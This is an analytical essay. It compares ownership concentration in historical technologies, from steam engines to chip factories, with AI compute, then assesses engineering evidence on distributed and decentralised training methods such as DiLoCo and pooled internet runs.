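A steam engine stood in the mine or factory it powered, so its owner was usually also its user. British builders put up more than 2,000 engines in the eighteenth century. The most famous firm, Boulton and Watt, built fewer than a quarter of them despite James Watt's patent. Ownership was about as dispersed as industry, but steam spread slowly. It did not match water as a source of power for British industry until around 1830, more than a century after the first Newcomen engine.

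Many small manufacturers also couldn't afford their own steam plant. Small engines wasted much more fuel than large ones, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), a history of how American factories changed from steam to electricity. These manufacturers rented floor space in a large building and used belts to connect their machines to a shaft turned by the landlord's engine.

Railways were produced and used by different people from the start. A company had to lay the whole line before it could sell a ticket. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, cost about £820,000, or roughly $100 million to $200 million in today's money. Despite such costs, Parliament passed more than 250 acts for new railways in 1846, and British railway investment reached about 7 percent of GDP in 1847. By 1850 passengers were making about 70 million journeys a year, roughly three for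 every person in Great Britain.

Competition among the builders faded as companies bought one another or failed, and in 1923 the government merged the roughly 120 that remained into four. Regulation, as well as competition, made travel cheap. An act of 1844 required companies to run at least one train a day with third-class fares of no more than a penny a mile. Railways became cheap to use but stayed expensive to build, and most towns depended on one or two companies.

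### Electricity: fewer generators, more motors

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned iron shafts that ran the length of the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Estimates of the power used just to turn the shafts range from about a third to three quarters of the engine's output.

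Factories switched from steam engines and shafts to electric motors in stages, as Devine describes. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts. Then they gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and finally they put a small motor on every machine. Motors made up under 5 percent of American factories' capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. Putting a motor on each machine required five to seven times as much total motor capacity as using a single shared motor, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load.

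Electricity generation shifted toward utilities. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, but in 1919 they bought electricity from utilities for 57 percent of it. Utilities owned about 40 percent of American generating capacity in 1907, 58 percent in 1917 and 77 percent in 1929. Factories' own generating capacity still rose more than fivefold between 1907 and 1929, while utilities' capacity rose elevenfold.

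Devine gives several reasons why the utilities won. Alternating current let one station serve customers many miles away. Steam turbines, which replaced steam engines in power stations, became cheaper per unit of capacity as they got bigger. A utility could also keep its generators busy for more of the day by serving both factories, which used power in working hours, and households, which used light in the evening. A factory that generated its own power needed a generator big enough for its busiest hour, which then sat partly idle the rest of the time.

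Giberson's *The central station and the isolated plant* quotes a 1907 magazine article by H. S. Knowlton that reads much like a modern advertisement for cloud computing. Knowlton reported that utility managers found it "preposterous" for businessmen to tolerate "scores of small installations, often poorly operated". The managers had a good case for small customers. In 1891 an engineer had calculated that a firm needing a little power should buy electricity, while a large plant would do better with its own steam engine. Few manufacturers were willing to throw away working equipment, so the utilities did best with new factories. In 1905 Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and installed them for free. For many small firms, the utility provided the first electric power they could afford.

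Power made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of a manufacturer's costs, so cheaper power alone didn't matter much. The larger gain came from arranging machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, which owners said raised output by 20 or 30 percent. Factories took decades to make this change. The economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that a similar delay could explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. Devine's figures fit the argument. Factories had been using electric motors since the 1880s, but output per hour in American manufacturing grew by only 1.3 percent a year before 1919, compared with 3.1 percent a year after.

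Ownership of electric power in the United States became concentrated after the technology had begun to spread. The number of private electric systems rose from about 2,800 in 1900 to 6,500 in 1920, according to EBSCO's *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 (PUHCA)*. Edison's early direct-current stations could reach customers only within about a mile, so every town needed its own. Once power could be transmitted farther, one company could serve a whole region.

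Samuel Insull, a former assistant of Edison's, arrived in Chicago in 1892 and within ten years had a virtual monopoly of central-station electric service, which he won partly by charging low rates, according to the Encyclopedia of Chicago. According to a PBS interview about Insull, he persuaded the city's streetcar companies to buy their power from him, then used the contract to raise the money for the Fisk Street station of 1903, the first really large generating plant. Adding customers reduced his unit cost, which let him lower prices and attract more customers. Today's data centre owners also borrow against long contracts with a few very large customers.

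In the 1920s holding companies, which owned shares in utilities or in other holding companies, bought up the local systems. Insull chaired boards that controlled utilities in 32 states, according to *Public Utilities Holding Company Act*. By 1932 three groups, including Insull's, controlled nearly half of the electricity generated in the United States, the SEC Historical Society reports. The forty largest controlled 89 percent. Electricity generation was less concentrated than AI compute, 71 percent of which is owned by five companies. But utilities had more power over their customers than their national shares suggest, because a household could usually buy from only one of them, while a company that rents AI chips can choose among several owners.

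Electricity has become much cheaper for American households in real terms. In the early 1900s they paid just under 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. They pay roughly the same nominal price today, although consumer prices in general have risen more than thirtyfold.

### Computing, and why Grosch's law failed

The first commercial computers were at least as exclusive as today's AI clusters. A UNIVAC I cost more than $1 million in 1951, about $15 million in today's money, and its makers built fewer than 50. IBM later took around 70 percent of the market, and in the 1960s it spent about $5 billion on the System/360, a new family of machines. That is around $50 billion in today's money, slightly more than the estimated cost of Colossus 2.

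Engineers had a rule that explained why computers should be large. Herbert Grosch, who worked at IBM, proposed in the late 1940s that computing power rises with the square of a machine's price:

P = k × C²

In the formula P = k × C², P is computing power, C is the price and k is a constant that rises as technology improves. The cost per unit of computing is C/P, or 1/(k × C), so a machine that costs twice as much does each calculation for half the price. Suppose a company can buy one computer for $1 million or several for $10,000 each. The large machine costs 100 times as much as a small one and has 10,000 times the power, so matching it would take 10,000 small machines, which would cost $100 million.

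If that held for all computers, people would have bought small ones only for convenience. The sensible arrangement would have been a few enormous machines with everyone connected by telephone line, and many people in the 1960s expected this. They called it the "computer utility", by analogy with Insull's business. Engineers had already invented time-sharing, in which a computer switches rapidly between users so that each seems to have it alone. MCJ's *How Data Centers Became the Hidden Backbone of Our Modern World*, a short history by venture investors, calls this the first of several ways to get more work out of an expensive machine.

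Kenneth Knight's 1966 study of computers from the 1950s and early 1960s found economies of scale at least as strong as Grosch had proposed. In 1985, Phillip Ein-Dor found that Grosch's law still held, but only within a class of machines, such as mainframes or minicomputers. Users did best to buy from the smallest class that could do the job. Haim Mendelson reanalysed the question in 1987 and found no economies of scale at all, so twice the money bought about twice the computing power.

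The main cause was the microprocessor, which put a computer's whole processor on one chip. Designing a chip is expensive but making another copy is cheap, so the advantage shifted from the largest machines to the ones that sold the most. Makers of small computers also adopted each new generation of chips quickly, while a mainframe took years to design. IBM's prices may have helped the law look true at first, because a dominant seller can decide how much more to charge for a faster model.

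The price of a whole computer fell quickly. Digital Equipment's PDP-8 sold for about $18,000 in 1965, and the Altair 8800, an early personal computer sold as a kit, cost $439 in 1975. Starting a computer company also became cheaper. Apple started with $250,000 from an investor in 1977, about $1.4 million today, because it could buy its processors from a chip company. Hundreds of firms made personal computers in the following years. Half of American households had one by 2000, 25 years after the Altair.

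Personal computers were widely owned, and people could assemble them in a rented garage, but a few companies dominated the supply of some components. Hardly anyone could make the processors. By 2000 Intel made most of them, and Microsoft's operating system ran on more than 90 percent of personal computers.

Computing had also begun to move back to shared machines before the AI boom. Companies had filled rooms with small servers that stood idle most of the time. New software let one server do the work of dozens, and in 2006 Amazon began to rent out servers by the hour. MCJ argues that all these steps happened because higher utilisation lowers the cost of each unit of work, which favours centralisation. The personal computer interrupted this trend because it was cheap enough to leave idle.

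### Mobile phones

No other expensive machine has matched the mobile phone's fall in price and growth in users. Motorola's first handheld mobile phone sold for $3,995 in 1983, about $13,000 in today's money. By the end of 2007, the world had about one mobile subscription for every two people.

Yet a handset is useless without a network, and the network business never became cheap to enter. Radio spectrum is limited, so governments license only a few operators in each country. In 2000, the British government sold five licences for third-generation networks for a total of £22.5 billion. The cheapest cost £4 billion, about $10 billion in today's money, and its buyer still had to put up the masts. Bidders paid that much at the height of a stock market boom, and licences elsewhere were often far cheaper. Still, the pattern is closer to electricity than to the personal computer, because billions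 of people own handsets but only a handful of companies in each country own the networks.

### Chip factories and nuclear weapons

As chips became much cheaper, the factories that make them became much more expensive. The investor Arthur Rock raised $2.5 million to start Intel in 1968. "Rock's law", later named after him, is the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. A leading factory now costs $20 billion or more. Using Intel's starting capital as a crude stand-in for the cost of an early factory, the cost has doubled about every four and a half years, without adjusting for inflation.

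Each generation of chips has smaller features and needs more precise machines to print them, and each time some companies have decided not to pay for the upgrade. About 25 companies could make the most advanced chips at the start of the 2000s. By the early 2020s, only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel could. Throughout this period, the cost of entry rose while the cost of a fixed capability fell, as with AI models.

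The concentration of chip manufacturing did not prevent new companies from designing chips. TSMC, founded in 1987, makes chips for other companies and sells none under its own name, so a designer doesn't need a factory. Nvidia, for example, has never owned one. This arrangement works as long as the factory's owner doesn't compete with its customers and has room for their orders. AI developers that rent compute are in a less secure position, because several of the companies they rent from also build AI models.

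Nuclear weapons hardly spread at all. The Manhattan Project cost the United States about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion in today's dollars. About 4 percent of that went to the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, and more than 80 percent went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Physicists in many countries soon understood the principle of the bomb, but a government that wanted one still had to build such plants.

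Later nuclear weapons programmes were cheaper than the American one. South Africa built six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s for a small fraction of what the United States had spent, then dismantled them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, more than 80 years after the first test, and many more could afford them. Treaties, inspections, export controls and alliances have limited the number at least as much as cost has. An important difference from AI is that a second bomb needs as much uranium as the first, while anyone who has a trained model's parameters can copy them for almost nothing.

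### The cases side by side

The table gives costs in today's dollars, adjusted using consumer prices. Several entries are accurate only to the nearest order of magnitude. "Mass use" means that about half of households or people had the product. For steam, it means that steam matched water power in industry, and for railways, it means about three journeys per person per year.

| Case | What a newcomer had to pay for | Cost in today's money | Peak yearly investment (share of GDP) | Number of producers | Years to mass use |
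|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines (Britain) | One factory engine, around 1800 | A few hundred thousand dollars | No reliable figure | Thousands of factories and mines | About 120 |
| Railways (Britain) | The Liverpool–Manchester line, 1830 | $100–200 million | About 7% (1847) | Hundreds of companies, then four from 1923 | About 20 |
| Central power stations (US) | Edison's first New York station, 1882 | $10–20 million | About 1% (1920s) | 6,500 systems in 1920; three groups with nearly half of output by 1932 | About 40 |
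| Mainframe computers (US) | IBM's System/360 range, 1960s | About $50 billion | Under 0.5% (around 1970) | About eight, one of them dominant | Never |
| Personal computers (US) | Apple's early funding, 1977 | About $1.4 million | About 1% (all computers, 2000) | Hundreds | 25 |
| Mobile phone networks | A British licence, 2000 | About $10 billion, plus the network | 1.2% (all US telecoms, 2000) | A few per country | About 25 |
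| Chip factories | One leading factory, 2020s | $20 billion or more | 0.2% (world, 2022) | Three at the frontier | Does not apply |
| Nuclear weapons | The Manhattan Project | About $35 billion | 0.4% (US, 1944) | Nine countries | Never |
| AI | A campus the size of Colossus 2 | About $47 billion | 1.4% so far (US, early 2026) | About five large American developers, and several in China | One person in eight uses ChatGPT weekly after 3.5 years |

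As a share of GDP, the AI boom is about as large as the telecoms boom of 2000 and about a fifth the size of the British railway boom in 1847. AI stands out for the cost of a single plant. The only comparable projects are System/360, which IBM funded when it dominated the computer industry, and the Manhattan Project, which the US government funded during the Second World War.

Some of these comparisons are unsound. The most misleading one is about how long the assets last. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research institution, points out that utilities and pipelines stay economically useful for decades, while computing hardware that still works can become uncompetitive within a few years. British trains still run through tunnels from the 1840s. According to MCJ, telecoms companies had put less than 10 percent of their fibre-optic cable into use by 2000, but the rest was there for later users,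 whereas an AI chip left unused for ten years would be nearly worthless.

The buildings and power connections of a data centre are long-lived but make up less than a third of its cost. If all American spending on data centres and computing equipment, which totals 1.4 percent of GDP, divides the same way, long-lived assets account for less than 0.5 percent of GDP. On that basis, the AI boom adds much less to the country's permanent infrastructure than the railway boom did.

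The short life of AI chips can strengthen or weaken concentration. An owner has to keep spending just to keep its position, which only rich companies can do. But a newcomer has to match only what the leader has bought in the last few years. By contrast, a rival of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway would have had to dig its own cuttings, and its new line would have been no better than the existing one.

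Using consumer prices to convert old costs into "today's money" also understates how large they were relative to the economy of the time. Adjusted for consumer prices, the Manhattan Project's $2 billion is about $35 billion today. But it was almost 0.9 percent of American GDP in 1945, and the same share of GDP today is more than $250 billion. By that measure, the Manhattan Project was several times as large an effort as Colossus 2. The two methods differ more for older cases, so the table makes early railways and power stations look easier to enter than they were.

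The GDP shares are also hard to compare because British railways served Britain and British savers paid for most of them, while American data centres serve customers all over the world. The last column also favours AI. ChatGPT reached one person in eight in three and a half years, but those people already owned phones and had internet connections. Mobile phones took about 17 years to reach the same share because phone companies first had to build the networks and sell the handsets.

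### The reversed case and the closest parallels

Between the 1960s and 2000, people moved computing work from shared machines to their own. AI reverses that shift, because someone who asks a chatbot to write a program or edit a letter sends the work to a shared machine, often from a computer that could have done the whole job with older software.

Hardware prices don't support the idea that Grosch's law is back. MCJ compares the price of one H100-class chip to that of a small car and puts an eight-chip machine at around half a million dollars, or more than $60,000 per chip. Some of that pays for the fast links between chips and for other components, but buying eight chips together clearly doesn't bring a discount. If large AI machines are better value than small ones, the advantage must come from the work itself, which may be too big for a few chips, or from how busy the chips are.

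The cost of an hour of computing depends heavily on how busy the chip is. A $30,000 chip that lasts five years costs about $16 a day. An owner who uses it for half an hour a day pays about $33 per hour of use, while a company that keeps it busy for 17 hours a day pays about $1, before electricity and staff. Insull's generators had the same advantage over a factory's own. Personal computers became cheap enough that people could own one without keeping it busy.

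Central power stations are therefore a much closer parallel. As with AI, the plants grew and the price per unit of output fell. Small customers gained the most, and some large ones kept their own plants. The main difference is that Edison's stations could supply only nearby customers, so the United States had thousands of power companies before it had a few large groups. Distance hardly matters to a chatbot's users, so AI companies never needed a data centre in every town. That may be one reason ownership of AI was concentrated almost from the beginning.

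Laurits Christensen and William Greene found in 1976 that, by 1970, most American electricity came from companies that were already too large to lower their costs by growing further. Nobody has found the size at which AI companies would stop lowering their costs by growing, but the history of electricity is a reason to think there may be one.

Chip factories are the other close parallel, since each generation of leading factories costs more and fewer companies are willing to pay for one. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading AI machine was doubling every year. At those rates, the machine's cost would rise sixteenfold in the time a factory's cost doubles. Chip making took about 20 years to go from 25 leading companies to three, whereas AI started with only a handful of leading developers.

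The mainframe is the best historical reason not to expect AI computing to stay concentrated. In the 1960s IBM had most of the market and a product line that would cost $50 billion in today's money to match. Its rivals never matched it, and IBM still sells mainframes. IBM lost its hold on computing because other companies sold small machines to people who had never had a computer. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a model that runs on a laptop or phone and is good enough for most of what people now send to a data centre.

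## Engineering tests of whether training must happen in one place

Training is the part of AI that seems to need one enormous machine, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. How far apart the chips can be depends on how much data they exchange and how often.

### How developers divide a training run

Training repeats one step, often hundreds of thousands of times. The chips take a batch of text, predict each next token and measure the error. They then work backwards through the model to calculate a gradient for each parameter, which indicates how to change it to reduce the error. The chips adjust the parameters and start on the next batch.

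A large model doesn't fit on one chip. The 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, take up about 1.3 trillion bytes at two bytes each, which would fill the memory of 17 H100s before training began. Developers therefore split the work across chips in several ways at once, as Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains.

| Way of splitting | What each chip or group of chips does | What it exchanges | How often |
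|---|---|---|---|
| By data (data parallelism) | Holds a copy of the model and processes part of the batch | Gradients for the whole model | Once per step |
| By layer (pipeline parallelism) | Holds some of the model's layers, which run in sequence | The output of its last layer | Each time a piece of the batch moves on |
| Within a layer (tensor parallelism) | Does part of each large multiplication | Partial results | After every one or two multiplications |
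| By expert (expert parallelism) | Holds some of a layer's "experts", of which each token uses only a few | Tokens sent to the experts, and the results | In every layer that has experts |

Falcon-180B's developers trained 64 copies of the model at once. They cut each copy into eight groups of layers and divided each group among eight chips, which took 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips.

Links between chips get much slower with distance. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, while servers in the same building exchange tens. A typical home connection uploads 60 megabits (0.0075 gigabytes) a second, tens of thousands of times less than chips in the same server exchange. Distance also adds delay, because light in fibre takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre.

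The last column of the table below shows only the delay that splitting each layer across such a link would add. It uses Epoch AI's example of a model with 120 layers and four exchanges per layer, or 480 exchanges per step.

| Link | Capacity | Delay | Waiting time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a server or rack | Hundreds of gigabytes a second | About 9 microseconds | 4 milliseconds |
| Within a building | Tens of gigabytes a second | About the same | 4 milliseconds |
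| 1,000 km of dedicated fibre | As much as the owner pays for | 5 milliseconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Home internet | 0.0075 gigabytes a second (upload) | 50 milliseconds or so | 24 seconds |

A step in a large run may last only a few seconds, so developers keep tensor parallelism on the fastest links and split by layer across the slower links between servers. Splitting by data is the natural choice for chips that are far apart because it needs only one exchange per step, although that exchange is very large.

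Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long the exchanges would take if DeepSeek-V3's developers had used home connections. They trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 steps. At each step, every copy has to send and receive 671 billion gradients of 32 bits each:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

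At eight days a step, 235,000 steps take about 5,000 years. (No home computer could hold the model either, but the example concerns only the links.)

By the same calculation, all the exchanges together would take 32 years over a business line of 10 gigabits a second, about four months at a terabit a second, and half an hour at 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) a second. No internet provider sells a 6-petabit connection, but a company can lay its own fibre.

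### A 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training network spread across many sites, because few utilities could supply that much power in one place. Its data centres would sit next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect them. Over 100 days, the network would train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens. That would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times as many as were used to train Grok 4.

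Each site has a full copy of the model and processes part of every batch. Whether this works depends on how quickly the sites can exchange gradients.

- **Time per step.** With 1.1 billion tokens in a batch, the run has 1.8 million steps. Fitting them into 100 days leaves 4.8 seconds for each.
- **Delay.** A signal takes 4,800 × 5 microseconds, or 24 milliseconds, to go round the ring. The switches at the 23 sites add less than one millisecond.
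- **Transmission.** At 16 bits each, 72 trillion gradients come to about 1.15 petabits. At 6 petabits a second, sending them takes about 190 milliseconds.

The total is about 215 milliseconds, or 4.5 percent of a step. Epoch AI rounds this up to 5 percent, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The real delay would probably be smaller, because the sites can start sending gradients for some layers while they calculate the rest.

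The weakest assumption is the batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, which Epoch AI extrapolated from research on smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3's batches held 63 million. Beyond some size, adding more text to a batch barely improves the gradients, so the developer can't simply choose a bigger one. With batches of 63 million tokens, each step of the 10-gigawatt run would last 0.27 seconds, and an exchange of 0.215 seconds would add almost 80 percent to the training time. More fibre would help, but even with unlimited capacity, the 24-millisecond delay would add 9 percent.

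Small batches also limit the size of efficient training runs inside a single building. Epoch AI earlier estimated that moving data between and within chips would make runs above 2 × 10²⁸ operations inefficient even in one cluster, but that faster growth in batch sizes could raise the limit to about 3 × 10³⁰.

The fibre is cheap compared with the data centres it connects. Laying it underground costs about $53,000 per kilometre, and the fibre and its casing cost another $6,700, so 4,800 kilometres would cost roughly $290 million. Switches at the 23 sites add $120 million, for a total of $410 million. Epoch AI compares this with $90 billion for constructing the data centres, but also says that data centres cost about $12 million per megawatt. Those two figures seem inconsistent, since 10,000 megawatts would cost $120 billion at that rate.

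According to the appendix, the $12 million (more precisely $11.7 million) is the cost of a megawatt of computing equipment, while the 10 gigawatts also have to power cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI assumes that a site draws 1.35 megawatts for each megawatt of computing. Dividing $11.7 million by 1.35 gives about $8.7 million per megawatt of total power, which Epoch AI rounds to $9 million. At that price, 10,000 megawatts cost $90 billion.

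The network estimate appears to omit the cost of optical transceivers, since it lists only fibre, casing and switches. At 800 gigabits per channel, a 6-petabit link needs 7,500 channels, each with a transceiver at both ends, so the 23 links would need about 345,000 transceivers. At an assumed price of $5,000 each, they would add $1.7 billion and bring the network's cost to five times the stated figure. The network would still cost less than 1 percent of the roughly $300 billion needed for 10 gigawatts of equipped data centres, based on Epoch AI's more recent estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt of total power.

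Companies have already linked data centres for training over shorter distances or at a smaller scale. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring data centre buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft has said it wants to link its large AI sites in different regions so they can train models together.

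Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can get enough power for one. A long network has more parts that can fail, and fibre that crosses several states needs permits in each. A future training method might also need more communication than the fibre could carry, while a single campus could run any method that works across many sites.

Epoch AI chose a difficult case, a run spent entirely on predicting text. Developers now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning, in which copies of the model attempt tasks and a program scores the results. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, and the copies can be a few steps out of date without much harm. In a run called INTELLECT-2, the American company Prime Intellect collected attempts from more than 800 machines over the internet. Those machines used about four times as much compute as the ones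 that updated the model.

### DiLoCo: many local steps, then one exchange

A developer without its own fibre has to exchange less. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method for doing so called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on different text for H steps, without contacting the others.
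3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference shows how far its local training has moved the model.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. They use the average to update the shared starting copy, and everyone begins again from the result.

For M sites, where θ is the shared copy and θₘ is the copy at site m after its local steps, the average is

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

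Suppose one parameter starts at 10.0, and two sites move it to 9.0 and 9.4. The differences are 1.0 and 0.6, so their average, Δ, is 0.8, and a plain update would set the parameter to 9.2. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. This produced noticeably better models than plain averaging.

With H at 500, the sites exchange data one five-hundredth as often, and the DiLoCo paper found only a small loss of quality. The 5,000 years in the DeepSeek example would shrink to about ten. Sending each number with 4 bits instead of 32 would cut that to a little over a year. Developers can reduce the data further by sending only the largest changes and adding the rest to a later exchange.

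The loss grows with the number of sites, because copies that train separately move in different directions. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Charles and colleagues in which going from one site to eight hurt training as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that pattern gives a factor of about six for 10,000 sites and 1.8 for the 23 sites of the 10-gigawatt design. At 23 sites, the developer would waste nearly half of its compute. A company spending $300 billion on data centres would do far better to pay for the fibre than to lose that much compute.

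Newer results suggest a smaller penalty. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, found that the updates from different sites point in almost unrelated directions. Averaging M such updates of equal length gives a result shorter by a factor of √M, so with 16 sites the shared model moves only a quarter as far as each site's own copy did. They fixed this by averaging the lengths and directions separately. In a test with 16 groups of chips, this raised a small model's average score on text questions from 52.7 to 54.5 percent, and on image questions from 28.2 to 33.6 percent.

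### Google's test across four regions

In the original DiLoCo, all sites still stop at each exchange and wait for the slowest. A fault at one site can therefore delay the rest, and faults are common in large runs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, according to Avraham and colleagues.

The decoupled version, which Google published in April 2026, removes the wait. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model, and cuts the model into 24 fragments. At every step the learners send one fragment to a central program, which averages what it receives and returns the result while the learners keep training. Each fragment is therefore updated once every 24 steps. The central program needs only one learner's contribution to proceed, though it waits briefly for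 others when there is time. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across four regions of the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight in one data centre. Ordinary data parallelism over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The researchers call that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run would have arranged more capacity between the sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a summary on Google DeepMind's website, says the run needed only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which data centres can usually get from existing connections.

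The published results for the 12-billion-parameter run concern speed, so the evidence on quality comes from other models. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with eight learners scored 68.0 percent on text questions and 55.3 percent on image questions, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 percent after ordinary training. A smaller model trained with 16 learners did slightly worse.

Other headline figures come from simulations. For a 5-billion-parameter model spread over eight data centres, keeping the chips busy 95 percent of the time would take 198 gigabits a second of bandwidth with ordinary training and 0.84 with the new method, if the learners send 4-bit numbers. In a simulated system of 1.2 million chips, with a failure about every 26 seconds, the new method did useful work 88 percent of the time. Conventional training reached 58 percent when it could drop the broken chips and continue, and 27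 percent, the figure Google's summary uses, when it stopped at every chip failure.

Several groups are now trying to further reduce the delays these exchanges cause. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) lets sites average their results with one random partner while a full average proceeds in the background, so one broken link doesn't stop the whole round. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) keeps two versions of the parameters and trains one while the sites exchange results from the other. The first paper tests models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and the second up to 0.5 billion.

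All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, which have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that their method did better relative to ordinary training as models grew or trained on more text, but nobody has published a test on a model as large as the leading ones. Dedicated fibre leaves the training calculation unchanged, so the quality of the resulting model is less uncertain.

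### Training by many owners over the internet

Most of the runs described so far have a single owner. Some small companies want thousands of people to pool their chips over the internet and train models that none of them could train alone. These companies face slow links, unequal machines, and participants who leave without notice or cheat.

According to Epoch AI, the largest models trained this way by the end of 2025 had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. The table adds runs from 2026. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For comparison, training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

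| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 times as many |
| Consilience, first run (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 1,700 times as many |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 1,000 times as many |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10²² | 19,000 times as many |

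*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with the right hardware could join. Each participant trained a full copy of the model for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results. Sending only the largest changes, in compressed form, cut the size of each exchange by a factor of 146. A checking program tested whether each participant's update improved the model's predictions. It also compared the improvement on that participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text, to catch people who copied someone else's work. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain.

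The resulting model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on almost twice as many tokens. The models used different training data, so this is only rough evidence that the method sacrifices little quality. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023. In his newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026), Jack Clark judged that users would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now.

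The run was open to anyone, and at least 70 participants contributed over its course, but on average only 17 did so in any one round. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which meant paying for a server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Macrocosmos, a rival developer, estimates in its post *Orion-100B* that renting those chips costs about $50 an hour, and concludes that "almost no one can join".

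Macrocosmos splits the model by layer, so that each participant needs only one chip. It trained Orion-100B, which has 100 billion parameters, on 48 older A100 chips in five American data centres, at about 65 percent of the speed of a conventional cluster. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, an article on a cryptocurrency news site, called it the largest decentralised run ever announced, which is true only of the number of parameters. Even at their full rated speed, 48 A100s would need about a year to do as many operations as Covenant-72B took.

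Pluralis-8B, a run organised by Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research, came closest to ordinary people training a model together. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics chips, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Pluralis divided the model into seven groups of layers and shrank the data passing between them about a hundredfold. The run got 63 percent as much training out of each unit of computing capacity as a conventional H100 cluster would have.

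Splitting by layer should work better as models grow. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data that passes between them but quadruples the calculation, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data. But the run with the cheapest hardware was also the smallest in the table, and wide participation and large scale have so far been achieved only separately.

Even Pluralis-8B had a central coordinator, a program run by Pluralis that decided which machines could join, assigned each one to a part of the model and could exclude it later by refusing to renew its credentials. The company also supplied some of the machines. No contributor held the whole model. Pluralis presents this as a way for contributors to keep the model's value among themselves, but it also means that a contributor can't leave with a working copy, as the user of an open-weight model can.

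### Whether pooled training can catch up

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used in the largest frontier runs had grown about fivefold. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in five years, around the end of 2030. Epoch AI calculates that it would take five and a half years.

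It gives reasons to doubt that the faster trend can last that long, mainly the limited number of chips that such projects could attract. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins on people's spare machines. At its peak it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly enough to train a leading model of 2023 or 2024. The Bitcoin network, whose participants earn money, has about $30 billion of equipment. The same sum would pay for about a gigawatt of AI computing, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

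From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that internet runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and so could keep growing at their current rate for three to six years. That seems too long, and correcting it strengthens Epoch AI's doubts. At 20-fold a year, growth by a factor of 50 takes 16 months and growth by a factor of 5,000 takes less than three years. By the end of the longer period, frontier runs growing fivefold a year would be nearly 100 times as large as Grok 4, and the largest internet runs would still be less than a tenth of that size.

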